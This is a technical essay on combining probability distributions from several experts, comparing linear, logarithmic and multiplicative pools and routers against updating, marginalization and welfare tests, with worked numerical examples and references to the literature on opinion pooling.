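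A top-one router must likewise keep its expert. Suppose it uses expert 2 at first and switches to expert 1 after a positive test. Its probability for a jumps from 0.1 to 0.857, although Bayes' rule would raise expert 2's probability only to 0.308. The switch may still be sensible if positive tests mark the cases where expert 1 is more accurate, but then the initial 0.1 was too low. Even under expert 2's model, the test has a 26% chance of being positive, so the system should expect its later probability for a to average at least 0.26 × 0.857 = 0.22. It reported 0.1 because that figure didn't include the router's information about the experts.

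Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, identified the general class of externally Bayesian pooling rules. As Dietrich and List explain the result, the weights of a logarithmic pool may depend on the experts' distributions, but they must be the same for any two sets of distributions if shared evidence could turn one set into the other.

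In the example, expert 1's probabilities divided by expert 2's are 6, 1 and 1/6 before the test, and 2.79, 0.46 and 0.077 after it. The proportions among these ratios stay the same because both experts multiplied by the same likelihoods, so weights may depend on them. With three or more experts, a gate could give less weight to one whose ratios to the others are extreme while still satisfying the condition. A gate that gives more weight to the more confident expert would violate it. Both experts have a highest probability of 0.6 before the test, but afterwards expert 1's is 0.857 and expert 2's is 0.462, so this gate would shift weight towards expert 1.

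### Credit for the expert who foresaw the evidence

Expert 1 gave the positive test a probability of 0.56 and expert 2 gave it 0.26, yet the logarithmic pool must still give them equal weight. Faria and Smith attribute this objection to the statistician Dennis Lindley and count it among the serious drawbacks of externally Bayesian pools. They argue that a group should shift its weights towards the better forecasters as evidence accumulates about who they are.

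The strength of the objection depends on why the experts disagree. If only one of them has the right model, the evidence should change the weights, and the repaired linear pool changes them by the right amount. If both models are reasonable readings of the same facts, a single result is weak evidence about which deserves more trust, and keeping the weights fixed does little harm. The axiom also restricts the weights only within one question, so once this patient's diagnosis is known, a group can use it to set new weights for the next patient. Treating all the patients as one large question would restore the restriction, since each diagnosis would then be evidence that must not change the weights.

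Faria and Smith propose a compromise for problems with several variables. The experts first agree on which variables influence which others, and the group then pools each variable's distribution separately, given the variables that influence it. External Bayesianity has to hold only for these separate pools, and only for evidence that fits the agreed structure. The weights can differ between variables, and the weights for a later variable can depend on the value of an earlier one. For example, a group of doctors could give the heart specialist more weight in predicting recovery if the diagnosis is a heart condition.

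This also gives a proper way to follow each expert on his or her own subject. In Hill's example, if everyone agrees that the two sectors are independent, the group can multiply Laura's distribution for labour by Ray's for real estate. The resulting probabilities sum to one because each of the two distributions does.

### Evidence that only one expert has

So far both experts have seen the test result. Now suppose that only expert 1 sees it. Pooling expert 1's updated distribution with expert 2's original one gives diagnosis a these probabilities:

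| Rule | Only expert 1 updates, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.479 | 0.683 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.473 | 0.643 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.615 | 0.615 |

The logarithmic pool now gives the test too little influence. It raises the likelihoods to the power of expert 1's weight, 1/2, so evidence that favours a over b by 4 to 1 counts as 2 to 1. With ten equally weighted experts, it would count as about 1.15 to 1. The multiplicative pool uses the evidence exactly once, so it still counts as 4 to 1.

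Multiplicative pools satisfy a condition that Dietrich and List call individualwise Bayesianity: the result must be the same whether one expert learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative pools satisfy it. These pools do so because a factor L(y) has the same effect on a product wherever it enters. The proof that no other pool does starts with experts whose distributions are all uniform and whose pooled result is p₀. Expert 1's actual distribution p₁ is what a uniform distribution becomes after an update on the likelihoods p₁(y), so the condition requires the pool to become p₀ × p₁, rescaled. Updating the other experts in the same way gives p₀ × p₁ × … × pₙ, rescaled, which is the multiplicative pool.

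The appropriate condition depends on what the experts know. Dietrich and List contrast experts who interpret the same information differently with experts who each have private information. As in the earlier example of two doctors and a drug dosage, agreement justifies extra confidence only to the extent that the experts' evidence is separate.

The choice of p₀ matters here too. Suppose two other doctors share a prior of 20% for a disease, and each raises it to 50% after a different, independent test. All the averages give 50%, and so does the plain product. But each test multiplied the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, so the two together should multiply them by sixteen, to 4:1, or 80%. Dividing out the shared prior once gives 80%. The plain product gives a lower figure because it counts the low prior twice, as *Every pooling rule has its world* warns. The doctors don't need to describe their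 tests to each other. Dietrich's earlier paper *Bayesian group belief* shows that a group can absorb all its members' separate information if they report their beliefs before and after receiving it, since comparing the two reveals the strength of the evidence.

The models being combined may each have their own evidence or may share it. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* describes networks of sensors that each make their own observations of a moving object, and contrasts them with ensembles whose members may all learn from the same data. It also describes a method for very large data sets that splits the data into parts, fits a model to each part and multiplies the results. If the parts are independent given the quantity of interest, a multiplicative pool gives the same answer as the full data would.

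Most of the gated systems in the previous sections give all the experts the same input, so the information in that input is shared evidence. The experts may still have learned different things in training. Dietrich and List acknowledge that neither of their simple cases covers information that only some experts share, or correlated private information.

Multiplying is riskiest when separate opinions have a common source. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) studies asking one language model several times for a prior distribution and combining the answers. These answers share the model's systematic errors, so adding more answers makes their product narrower without moving it closer to the truth. The paper proves that with enough answers, the range in which the product places the true value almost certainly misses it. If the answers had independent errors, their product would be exactly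 right.

### Six kinds of Bayesian group

Dietrich (2019), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, puts these conditions into one scheme. It asks who learns the evidence, and whether the evidence rules out some of the listed outcomes or, like the blood test, only changes their probabilities through likelihoods. Every rule that survives is a product of the experts' distributions, and the cases differ only in the exponents that they allow:

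| Evidence | Everyone learns it | One expert learns it | Any subset may learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out outcomes | At least one exponent above zero | All exponents above zero | All exponents above zero |
| Changes probabilities through likelihoods | Exponents sum to one | Every exponent is one | No rule works |

The theorems behind the table also require that uniform opinions pool to a uniform opinion and, in most cases, that the pool change continuously with the opinions. No ordinary linear pool appears in the table. If both experts learn that c is false, the probability of a under the linear pool is 0.458 when the experts update before pooling and 0.538 when the pool is updated afterwards.

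The bottom right cell is empty because, with two or more experts, the exponents cannot all be one and also sum to one. So no rule of this kind is fully consistent for a group that receives some evidence publicly and some privately. The conditions in the top row are weaker because ruling out an outcome multiplies its probability by zero and the others by one, before renormalizing, and zero and one stay the same when raised to any positive power.

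Dietrich argues that the impossibility arises only because the group's list of outcomes leaves out the evidence. A classifier with three diagnoses as its outcomes has no probability for a positive blood test, so the result can enter only as a set of likelihoods. If the experts instead gave probabilities to all six combinations of diagnosis and test result, a positive test would rule out three of them, and the more permissive top row would apply.

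A longer list makes the two orders agree, but a product still counts shared knowledge twice. Suppose both experts give probabilities to the six combinations and agree that the test is positive for 80% of patients with a. Under their multiplicative pool, the probability of a after a positive test is now 0.865 in either order, which is the double-counted figure from the first table. The pool also implies that the test is positive for 94% of patients with a, although both experts said 80%. The logarithmic pool keeps the 80% and still gives a probability of 0.643 for a after a positive test.

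Dietrich also considers experts who disagree so radically that each outcome has probability zero under at least one of them, as in the two-token example. If such disagreement is allowed, only dictatorships give the same result whether likelihoods that everyone learns are applied before or after combining. Top-one routing with a fixed choice of expert is therefore the only rule in the first table that meets this condition whatever the experts report.

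### Opinions that arrive one at a time

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, apply a similar test to opinions themselves. A reader is 40% confident that a candidate will win, and then reads a column by an equally competent and well-informed writer who puts the chance at 80%. The reader combines the two figures and must then adjust other beliefs to fit. Jeffrey conditionalization does this by leaving all probabilities given a win, and all probabilities given a loss, unchanged. Later the reader finds a second column, about a different race. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that the order of the two columns should not affect the reader's final beliefs.

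In their example, the reader starts with a probability of 0.3 that both candidates win, 0.1 that only the first does, 0.2 that only the second does and 0.4 that neither does. The first column gives its candidate 80%, and the second gives its candidate 60%. If the reader takes a simple average each time, the second candidate's final probability is 0.592 when the first column is read first and 0.627 when the second is. If the reader multiplies and rescales, it is 21/29, or 0.724, in either order, because each column multiplies the four starting probabilities by fixed numbers and the order of multiplication makes no difference. Multiplying also gives a more extreme result than averaging. It combines the reader's 40% for the first candidate with the column's 80% to give 73%, while averaging gives 60%.

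Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplication is the only rule that always achieves this, given four conditions:

- Swapping the two opinions does not change the result.
- Two opinions of 1/2 combine to 1/2.
- If one opinion is 1/2, raising the other raises the result.
- The result changes continuously with the opinions.

Equally weighted geometric averaging meets all four conditions and is externally Bayesian, but its result depends on the order of the columns. In the order test, each column is a fresh source that the reader adds to earlier ones, while external Bayesianity concerns evidence that reaches every expert at once. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, shows that externally Bayesian pools are exactly those that commute with Jeffrey conditionalization on shared evidence. This holds only if the evidence is described by how much it multiplies the odds,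 not by the new probabilities it produces.

A reader who ignores every column also ends up with the same opinions in any order. That reader is a dictator, and both the first condition, symmetry, and the third rule out this policy. Pettigrew and Weisberg accept that symmetry often fails, because one party is often better informed, and they limit their argument to peers.

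## Merging outcomes before or after combining, and why only a dictatorship passes both tests

Suppose that diagnosis b calls for an operation and that a and c do not. A surgeon then needs only the probability of b, and the system can merge a and c into a single outcome, "not b", either before or after it pools the experts. In the running example, expert 1 gives a, b and c the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and expert 2 gives them (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Merging a and c leaves both experts with the same report, 0.3 for b and 0.7 for "not b". With equal weights, the probability of b comes out as follows:

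| Rule | Merge a and c, then pool | Pool, then merge a and c |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Top-one routing to either expert | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A rule has the marginalization property if merging outcomes before combining the experts' reports gives the same result as merging them afterward, whatever the experts report and whichever outcomes the system merges. The linear pool and dictatorships have this property, but the two product rules do not.

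### Where the extra probability for b comes from

Before it renormalizes, the logarithmic pool gives a group of outcomes this weight:

weight of group = Π pᵢ(group)^wᵢ × Z(group)

Here pᵢ(group) is expert i's total probability for the group, and Z(group) is the normalizing constant from pooling the experts' conditional distributions within the group. Z(group) equals one if the experts agree on the relative probabilities inside the group, and it is lower if they disagree. Given "not b", expert 1 assigns 6/7 to a and 1/7 to c, and expert 2 assigns the reverse, so Z is about 0.70. Their disagreement therefore lowers the weight of "not b" from 0.70 to 0.49. The weight of b stays at 0.30, so its pooled probability is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.49), or about 0.38.

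A sharper disagreement has a larger effect. Suppose that, given "not b", expert 1 were 99% sure of a and expert 2 were 99% sure of c. The logarithmic pool would then put b at 0.68, although both experts still gave it 0.3.

This gives some power to whoever draws up the list of outcomes. Dietrich and List call the use of this power agenda manipulation, and note that a rule with the marginalization property is immune to it. Under such a rule, nobody can change the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list. But the designer of an image classifier that pools logarithmically could raise the pooled probability of "cat" by splitting the label "dog" into breeds on which the experts disagree, even if every expert's probability for "cat" stayed the same.

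### One event at a time

McConway, who introduced the marginalization property in 1981, proved that it is equivalent to eventwise independence. Under this condition, the pool's probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, though the formula may differ between events.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana give a version of the proof in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*. If eventwise independence holds, merging other outcomes doesn't change the experts' probabilities for an event, so it doesn't change the pool's either. For the other direction, we can merge all the outcomes inside any event into one and all the outcomes outside it into another. This leaves only each expert's probability for the event. If the merging doesn't change the pool's probability for the event, it must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

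Elkin and Pettigrew defend the condition with the example of a group that has opinions about a coin toss and about the global temperature. It would be odd if the group's probability of heads depended on what its members thought about the temperature. Dietrich and List add that the condition has a practical advantage, because it lets a panel divide a large problem into separate events and settle them one by one.

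With three or more outcomes, eventwise independence and unanimity preservation together leave only the linear pools. Write G(a, x) for the pool's probability of a when x is the list of the experts' probabilities for a, and let y be their list for b. The events a and b cannot both occur, so the pool's probabilities must add up:

G(a or b, x + y) = G(a, x) + G(b, y)

If all the experts report the same distribution and it gives b zero, unanimity preservation requires the pool to give b zero too. So G(b, y) is zero whenever y is a list of zeros, and by the equation, "a or b" then follows the same formula as a. Setting a to zero instead shows that "a or b" also follows the same formula as b. One formula G therefore covers all these events, and it satisfies G(x + y) = G(x) + G(y). The only functions that satisfy this and stay between 0 and 1 multiply each expert's probability by a fixed nonnegative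 number and sum the results. Those numbers are the weights, and they sum to one because the pool must give an outcome probability one when every expert does.

The third outcome is necessary in this proof because it takes up whatever probability a and b leave over, which lets x and y vary separately. Unanimity preservation matters less. Without it, the pool could also give some weight to a fixed distribution that no expert supplied.

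### Pooling a text whole or token by token

A language model's outcomes are sequences of tokens, and its prediction for the first token merges all the sequences that begin with that token. Suppose two experts model sequences of two tokens. Both give the first token, X or Y, a probability of one half each. Both also agree that A and B are equally likely after X. After Y, expert 1 gives A and B the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and expert 2 gives them (0.1, 0.9). Equally weighted logarithmic pooling then has two possible results:

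| Sequence | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Pool of whole sequences | Pool of each token in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| XB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| YA | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| YB | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

Pooling whole sequences gives X a probability of 0.625, while pooling token by token gives it 0.5. The difference comes from the experts' disagreement after Y. The pooled weights of the two possible second tokens are each √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so they sum to 0.6. Token-by-token pooling divides by 0.6 at the second step, so the sequences that begin with Y keep their total weight of 0.5. Whole-sequence pooling normalizes only once, over all four sequences, so the weight of those that begin with Y falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The probability of X is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625.

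The two procedures differ only in the probabilities they assign to the first token. After Y, both assign probability one half to each of A and B. External Bayesianity guarantees this because the appearance of Y is evidence shared by both experts.

In general, pooling whole sequences is equivalent to multiplying each sequence's probability under token-by-token pooling by the normalizing constants from all its steps, then renormalizing, so the effect grows with length. If Y led to ten further tokens with this much disagreement at each, and X led to ten on which the experts agreed, the factor for Y would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. X would then have a probability of 0.994, although neither expert gave it a probability above one half.

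A system that averages logits at each step avoids this and returns 0.5, which matches the experts' probability for the first token. But its distribution over texts is not the logarithmic pool of the experts' distributions. To match that pool, it would have to account at each step for where the experts will disagree on later tokens. Linear pooling doesn't require this, and its first-token probability is correct under either procedure. However, its weights at each later step must depend on how well each expert predicted the earlier tokens.

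### How the two tests together leave only a dictator

Genest, in *Towards a consensus of opinion*, derives the linear pool from one set of axioms and the logarithmic pool from another. In a separate article of 1984, *A Conflict between Two Axioms for Combining Subjective Distributions*, Genest showed what happens when a group asks for both kinds of good behaviour at once: the resulting rule ignores every opinion except one. The argument can be set out with these premises:

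- There are at least three outcomes, and the experts may hold any distributions over them.
- The combined opinion is a single distribution, and it depends only on the experts' current distributions.
- Pooling preserves unanimity.
- The rule has the marginalization property.
- The rule is externally Bayesian.

The first four premises force the rule to be a linear pool with fixed weights. The last one then decides what the weights can be. Take two experts with weights w and 1 − w who both learn that an event E has occurred. The probability of a differs between the two orders by this amount:

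(pool, then update) − (update, then pool) = w(1 − w) × [p₁(E) − p₂(E)] × [p₁(a | E) − p₂(a | E)] / p(E)

Here p(E) is the pool's probability for E. If the experts in the running example learn that c is false, the difference is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.417 / 0.65 = 0.08, which is the gap between 0.538 and 0.458 in the previous section. The difference is zero only if the experts gave the evidence the same probability, if they give a the same probability after learning the evidence, or if one expert has all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew credit this result to Madansky. Since the experts can disagree on both probabilities, external Bayesianity requires w to be zero or one.

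The same holds for larger groups. Suppose one expert holds one distribution and all the others hold another. The group then behaves like two experts, so the lone expert's weight must be zero or one. This argument applies to each expert, and the weights sum to one, so exactly one expert has all the weight.

With only two outcomes, the two tests don't conflict. The only possible merge combines both outcomes, so the marginalization property places almost no constraint on the pool. The logarithmic pool, which in this case averages log-odds, passes both tests.

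The escape is narrow, however. Treating a, b and c as three separate yes-or-no questions and averaging the experts' log-odds on each can give probabilities that don't sum to 1. In the running example they are 0.29, 0.30 and 0.29, which sum to 0.88. Merging outcomes can also make experts disagree about likelihoods they previously shared. The earlier blood test is positive for 80% of patients with a and 20% of patients with b or c, and both experts accept these figures. If the system keeps only b and "not b", the experts no longer agree on how likely a positive result is given "not b". Expert 1 thinks such patients mostly have a and puts the likelihood at 71%, while expert 2 puts it at 29%. External Bayesianity covers only evidence whose likelihoods the experts share, so it no longer applies to this test.

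### A dictator who depends on the input

For a fixed input, a top-one router passes both tests, because it returns one expert's distribution unchanged.

However, new evidence usually becomes part of the input, and the previous section showed that the router then passes the updating test only if it keeps the same expert. A router that always did so would have a single dictator for each question and could switch experts only between questions.

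A router that picks one model per query therefore passes both tests on the response itself, because the same model produces every token. A router that picks an expert for each token can fail even the merging test. In the earlier example of the repeating and the changing expert, merging the sequences by their second token and then adopting either expert would give A a probability of one half, but the router made A certain.

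A router that uses the experts' confidence can fail the merging test even without a sequence. Suppose it picks the expert with the highest single probability. If the system merges b and c, expert 1's probabilities are (0.6, 0.4) and expert 2's are (0.1, 0.9), so the router picks expert 2. If the system merges a and b instead, the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), so the router picks expert 1.

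### Compound events that nobody asks about

The conflict depends on its premises, and critics doubt eventwise independence most. This premise applies to every event that the outcomes can form, including artificial ones. Dietrich and List see no reason why the group's probability for "snow or wind", for example, should depend only on the members' probabilities for that combination, when the members also have opinions about snow and about wind. Hill's example of Laura and Ray shows the harm, because a rule that uses only their shared 0.09 leaves out the disagreements behind it.

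One response is to impose the condition only on events of real interest. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* shows that, for a large class of restricted lists of events, linear pools are still the only rules left. For an even larger class, the pool must use the same formula for every event on the list, but the formula need not be linear.

This objection weakens the theorem, but the logarithmic pool still fails the merging test for many natural mergers, such as combining breeds into "dog" or grouping the diagnoses that do not need surgery.

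### Agreement that two events are unrelated

Eventwise independence also conflicts with preserving the experts' agreement that two events are independent. Suppose expert 1 gives each of two events a probability of 0.9, expert 2 gives each of them 0.1, and both regard the events as independent. The linear pool with equal weights gives each event 0.5. If the events were independent under the pool, the probability of both would be 0.25, but it is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41. Learning that one event has occurred would therefore raise the pool's probability for the other from 0.5 to 0.82.

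The excess of 0.16 equals w(1 − w) times the experts' disagreement about one event times their disagreement about the other, or 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8. It has nearly the same form as the gap in the updating test, and again only a dictatorship avoids it in every case. Stewart and Ojea Quintana report that, by a result of Lehrer and Wagner, only dictatorial linear pools always preserve independence when there are three or more disjoint events.

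The product rules do not preserve independence in general either, so this is not a point in their favour. The logarithmic pool keeps two coin tosses independent if the four combinations of heads and tails are the only outcomes. But if the list splits "two heads" into two versions, and one expert divides its probability between them 0.9 to 0.1 while the other divides it 0.1 to 0.9, the pooled probability of two heads falls from 0.25 to 0.17. Each coin's probability of heads is then 0.44, so independence would require the probability of two heads to be 0.20.

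How much this matters depends on why the experts regard the events as independent. Dietrich and List argue that a group should preserve independence when it reflects causal structure, but see no reason to when it is accidental. The jump from 0.5 to 0.82 can even be sensible. If one expert has the right model and nobody knows which, the first event is evidence for expert 1, so it should change the probability of the second.

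### What Bayesian learning from the reports requires

A stronger reason to give up eventwise independence comes from asking what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from the experts' reports. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2020) study experts who share a prior that gives every outcome positive probability. Each expert privately learns that some outcomes are false, updates the prior and announces the resulting probabilities. Everyone knows which pieces of information each expert might have received. The ideal response is to update the common prior on everything any expert has learned.

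An example with four equally likely outcomes, a, b, c and d, shows why no rule that combines probabilities one event at a time can give this response. Expert 1 has ruled out c and d, so it reports 0.5 each for a and b. If expert 2 has also ruled out c and d, the combined probability of b should be 0.5. If expert 2 has instead ruled out a and d, only b is left, so its combined probability should be 1. Expert 2 reports 0.5 for b in both cases, so the combined probability of b must also depend on expert 2's other probabilities.

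The linear pool gives b a probability of 0.5 in both cases. The logarithmic pool gives 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Under the logarithmic pool, any expert's zero rules out an outcome, and because the exponents sum to one, the remaining outcomes keep their prior proportions. The zeros here carry exactly the information that the experts have, although critics usually count this veto as a major defect of logarithmic pooling. Baccelli and Stewart prove that, under their assumptions, logarithmic pooling is the only rule that matches full Bayesian learning in this way. They also describe a trade-off, since the logarithmic pool needs more information than the linear pool, which can work from a single event's probabilities.

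The argument applies only to information that rules outcomes out and is always true. When private evidence merely makes some outcomes more likely than others, as the blood test does, the logarithmic pool gives it too little influence. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so neural experts that use one never rule an outcome out, unless a very small probability counts as close enough to zero. If an expert did mistakenly give the correct outcome a probability of zero, the pool would rule it out whatever the other experts reported.

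### Answering with a set of distributions

Another way to avoid this result is to drop the requirement that the combined opinion be a single distribution. Stewart and Ojea Quintana propose that a group answer with the set of all weighted averages of its members' distributions. In the running example, the probability of outcome a ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 across this set, and the probability of outcome b is always 0.3.

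This set passes both tests. The only probability it gives b is 0.3, whether a and c are merged before or after the experts are combined. When shared evidence arrives, the group updates every distribution in the set. As the previous section showed, updating a weighted average of the experts produces a weighted average of the updated experts with different weights. The change in weights made the order matter for a linear pool, but this set contains every possible weighting, so updating before or after combining gives the same set. After a positive blood test, the probability of a ranges from 0.308 to 0.857 in either order.

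Stewart and Ojea Quintana also consider a smaller set that contains only the experts' own distributions. The two versions compare as follows:

| Condition | All weighted averages | Experts' own distributions only |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalization property | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | Yes | Yes |
| Learning an event that every expert thinks irrelevant leaves the set of values unchanged | Yes | Yes |
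| Every distribution in the set keeps the independence on which the experts agree | No | Yes |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No |

The example of the two independent events explains the fourth and fifth rows. Under the equal average of the two experts, the events are dependent, because the probability of one rises from 0.5 to 0.82 given the other. The range for the whole set still stays at 0.1 to 0.9. The smaller set omits the averages, so the events are independent under every distribution in it.

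Neither set meets individualwise Bayesianity, the requirement that private evidence have the same effect before and after pooling. If only expert 1 sees the blood test and updates before pooling, the set's probabilities for a run from 0.1 to 0.857, whereas updating the whole set after pooling would raise the lower end to 0.308. Stewart and Ojea Quintana consider this difference desirable because they interpret the set as the group's common ground, which does not yet include what only one member knows.

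In the follow-up *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that the set of all averages also commutes with other methods of revision. One is imaging, which moves the probability of each excluded outcome to the most similar remaining outcome instead of rescaling the remaining probabilities. The linear pool commutes with imaging but not with Bayes' rule, and the reverse is true of the logarithmic pool. In *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities*, Ojea Quintana extends the approach to people who disagree about which outcomes are possible.

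The main drawback is that adding an expert can never narrow the set. Stewart and Ojea Quintana quote Robert Nau, who made this complaint about a similar method and expected a larger group to be able to give a more precise answer. They reply that more people usually have less common ground, and that a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence. That reply suits a panel at the start of an inquiry better than a system that must produce a forecast now. A language model, for example, has to draw its next token from one distribution.

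The sets also have no weights, so a single extreme opinion can widen them almost without limit. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an expert who knows this and reports a near-certainty to bias the group, leaving it with a range such as 0.01 to 0.99. Excluding that expert would require a judgement of competence, which the method does not provide.

### Giving the rule more than the current opinions

The group can keep a single distribution if the pooling rule may use more than the experts' current distributions. The linear pool with Bayes-updated weights also uses a record of the probability each expert assigned to the past evidence. It passes the merging test because it is a linear pool at any moment, and it passes the updating test because its weights change exactly as that test requires.

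Elkin and Pettigrew question external Bayesianity for much the same reason as Lindley. They argue that if two racing experts start with equal weights and only one expected yesterday's winner, that expert should have more weight today. On this view, the flaw in the conflict theorem is its assumption that the weights stay fixed.

In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) go further and propose combining the experts' evidence instead of their opinions. In their example, Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen ten tosses, three of them heads. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3, so any average of their opinions is also 0.3. But the average leaves out how much evidence they have, which the group needs to know in order to learn from new tosses. Suppose the next ten tosses all land heads and the group estimates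 the chance by the proportion of heads so far. If it treated its 0.3 as three heads in ten tosses, its new estimate is 13/20, or 0.65. If it treated its 0.3 as 33 heads in 110 tosses, its new estimate is 43/120, or about 0.36.

The figure of 33 in 110 is right only if Ahmed and Beatrice watched different tosses. If all ten of Beatrice's tosses were among Ahmed's hundred, the group has seen 30 heads in 100. The method counts shared evidence only once, then derives a distribution from the total and the members' priors. New tosses add to the same total whether they arrive before or after the members combine their evidence, so the method passes the updating test. If no tosses overlap, the proportion of heads in the total is an average of the members' own proportions, weighted by the number of tosses each has seen. Ahmed's weight is 100/110 at first, and it would fall if Beatrice watched more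 tosses alone.

The method works only if the members can exchange their evidence and identify the overlap. Babic and colleagues give the example of two doctors who have both examined a patient and can compare notes. A forecaster who receives only the predictions of two analysts cannot do this, and for such cases Babic and colleagues offer the method as a standard for judging which combinations are reasonable. Combining trained networks is usually closer to the forecaster's problem, because an expert's output does not show how many examples the expert was trained on, or how many of those another expert was also trained on.

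## Whether the combined system has coherent preferences

A distribution can describe what an expert believes or how it chooses. If a, b and c are restaurants instead of diagnoses, expert 1's (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is a policy that picks a 60% of the time. Language models use the same distribution over next words both to predict text and to generate it, so the distinction is less clear for them. The previous two sections tested the distributions as beliefs. The relevant tests for a policy are whether the system's choices are consistent with each other and whether they serve the experts' aims.

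### Adding utilities or drawing lots

Suppose that expert i attaches a utility Uᵢ(y) to each option and chooses by softmax, so that its policy pᵢ(y) is proportional to exp(Uᵢ(y)). The utilities then play the role of logits, and the identity for averaged logits gives:

logarithmic pool of the policies = softmax(Σ wᵢ Uᵢ)

A system that pools policies logarithmically therefore behaves like one chooser whose utility is the weighted sum of the experts' utilities. A linear pool behaves like a lottery over which expert decides. In the running example, the experts' utilities are (1.79, 1.10, 0) and (0, 1.10, 1.79), so the compromise option, b, has the highest total. The logarithmic pool picks b 38% of the time, and the linear pool picks it 30% of the time.

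The two pools also respond differently when an option disappears. If restaurant c closes, the experts' policies for the remaining two become (0.67, 0.33) and (0.25, 0.75). The linear pool switches from choosing a more often than b (0.35 to 0.30) to choosing b more often than a (0.54 to 0.46), although nothing about a or b has changed. The logarithmic pool chooses a 0.82 times as often as b whether c is open or not. This is another case of external Bayesianity, because removing an option works like evidence that rules out an outcome.

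A drawback of adding utilities is that they need a common scale across experts. If expert 1 triples all its utilities, the logarithmic pool moves to (0.56, 0.34, 0.09) and the linear pool to (0.49, 0.21, 0.30). Scaling up expert 1's utilities further could bring the probability of c close to zero in the logarithmic pool, but it would stay at 0.30 or more in the linear pool because of expert 2's half of the lottery.

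### Pools that benefit every expert

Lee, Kondor and Ngo ask when experts gain by joining a pool. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, they treat an expert's log-probability for an outcome as its utility. They chose this measure because language models train to maximize log-probability. If the pool produces outcomes with distribution q, then:

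welfare of expert i = Σ q(y) log pᵢ(y)

An expert benefits if this number is higher under the pool than when the expert acts alone, with q = pᵢ. Consider two experts with the distributions (0.799, 0.2, 0.001) and (0.799, 0.001, 0.2). Each scores about −0.51 alone. Their equally weighted logarithmic pool is about (0.966, 0.017, 0.017), and under it each scores −0.36, so both gain. Their linear pool is (0.799, 0.1005, 0.1005), and under it each scores −1.04, so both lose. The experts share a favourite, but each strongly dislikes the other's second choice. The logarithmic pool gives each second choice a probability of only about 1.7%, while the linear pool gives it about 10%.

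No linear pool can benefit some experts without harming another. The proof uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), which measures how spread out a distribution is. Let q be the linear pool. The average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, so the experts' weighted average welfare under the pool satisfies:

Σ wᵢ Σ q(y) log pᵢ(y) ≤ Σ q(y) log q(y) = −H(q)

Alone, expert i has welfare −H(pᵢ), so the weighted average is −Σ wᵢ H(pᵢ). Entropy is strictly concave, so H(q) is greater than Σ wᵢ H(pᵢ) when the experts' distributions differ. Pooling therefore lowers the average welfare and leaves at least one expert worse off.

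The logarithmic pool can benefit everyone only if there are three or more outcomes. With two outcomes, let xᵢ be expert i's probability for the first and x the pool's. Lee, Kondor and Ngo derive the change in welfare:

(x − xᵢ) log[xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)]

An expert gains only if the pool assigns a higher probability than the expert does to the outcome the expert favours. But the pooled probability lies between the experts' probabilities, so two experts cannot both gain. If they assign 0.6 and 0.9 to the same outcome, the logarithmic pool with equal weights assigns it 0.79, which helps the less confident expert and hurts the more confident one. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose. The normalised product of 0.6 and 0.9 is 0.93, which would benefit both, so the obstacle is that the pool's exponents sum to one.

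With three outcomes, a mutual gain is possible but not guaranteed. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that in some groups no choice of weights lets every member gain, and the experts in the running example are such a group. The product of their probabilities is at most 0.09 for any outcome, so their welfares add up to at most log 0.09, or −2.41. Acting alone, they have −0.90 each, a total of −1.80, so no distribution could make both better off. An expert that is itself a logarithmic pool of smaller experts may also gain from joining a group while one of its components loses.

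### Probabilities as desires

These results depend on treating a high probability as a wish. If the distributions are forecasts, an expert would judge a pool by how well it expects the pool to predict, which is Σ pᵢ(y) log q(y). Here the expert's own distribution supplies the averaging and the pool supplies the logarithm. This score is highest when q equals pᵢ, and any other q lowers it by KL(pᵢ ‖ q). By its own lights, then, no expert can gain from any pool. For the two experts who share a favourite, the measures give these scores:

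| What the expert cares about | Alone | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting outcomes to which it gives high probability | −0.51 | −0.36 | −1.04 |
| Predicting well, by its own beliefs | −0.51 | −0.85 | −0.64 |

The second row reverses the order of the pools, since the linear pool minimizes the weighted average of KL(pᵢ ‖ q).

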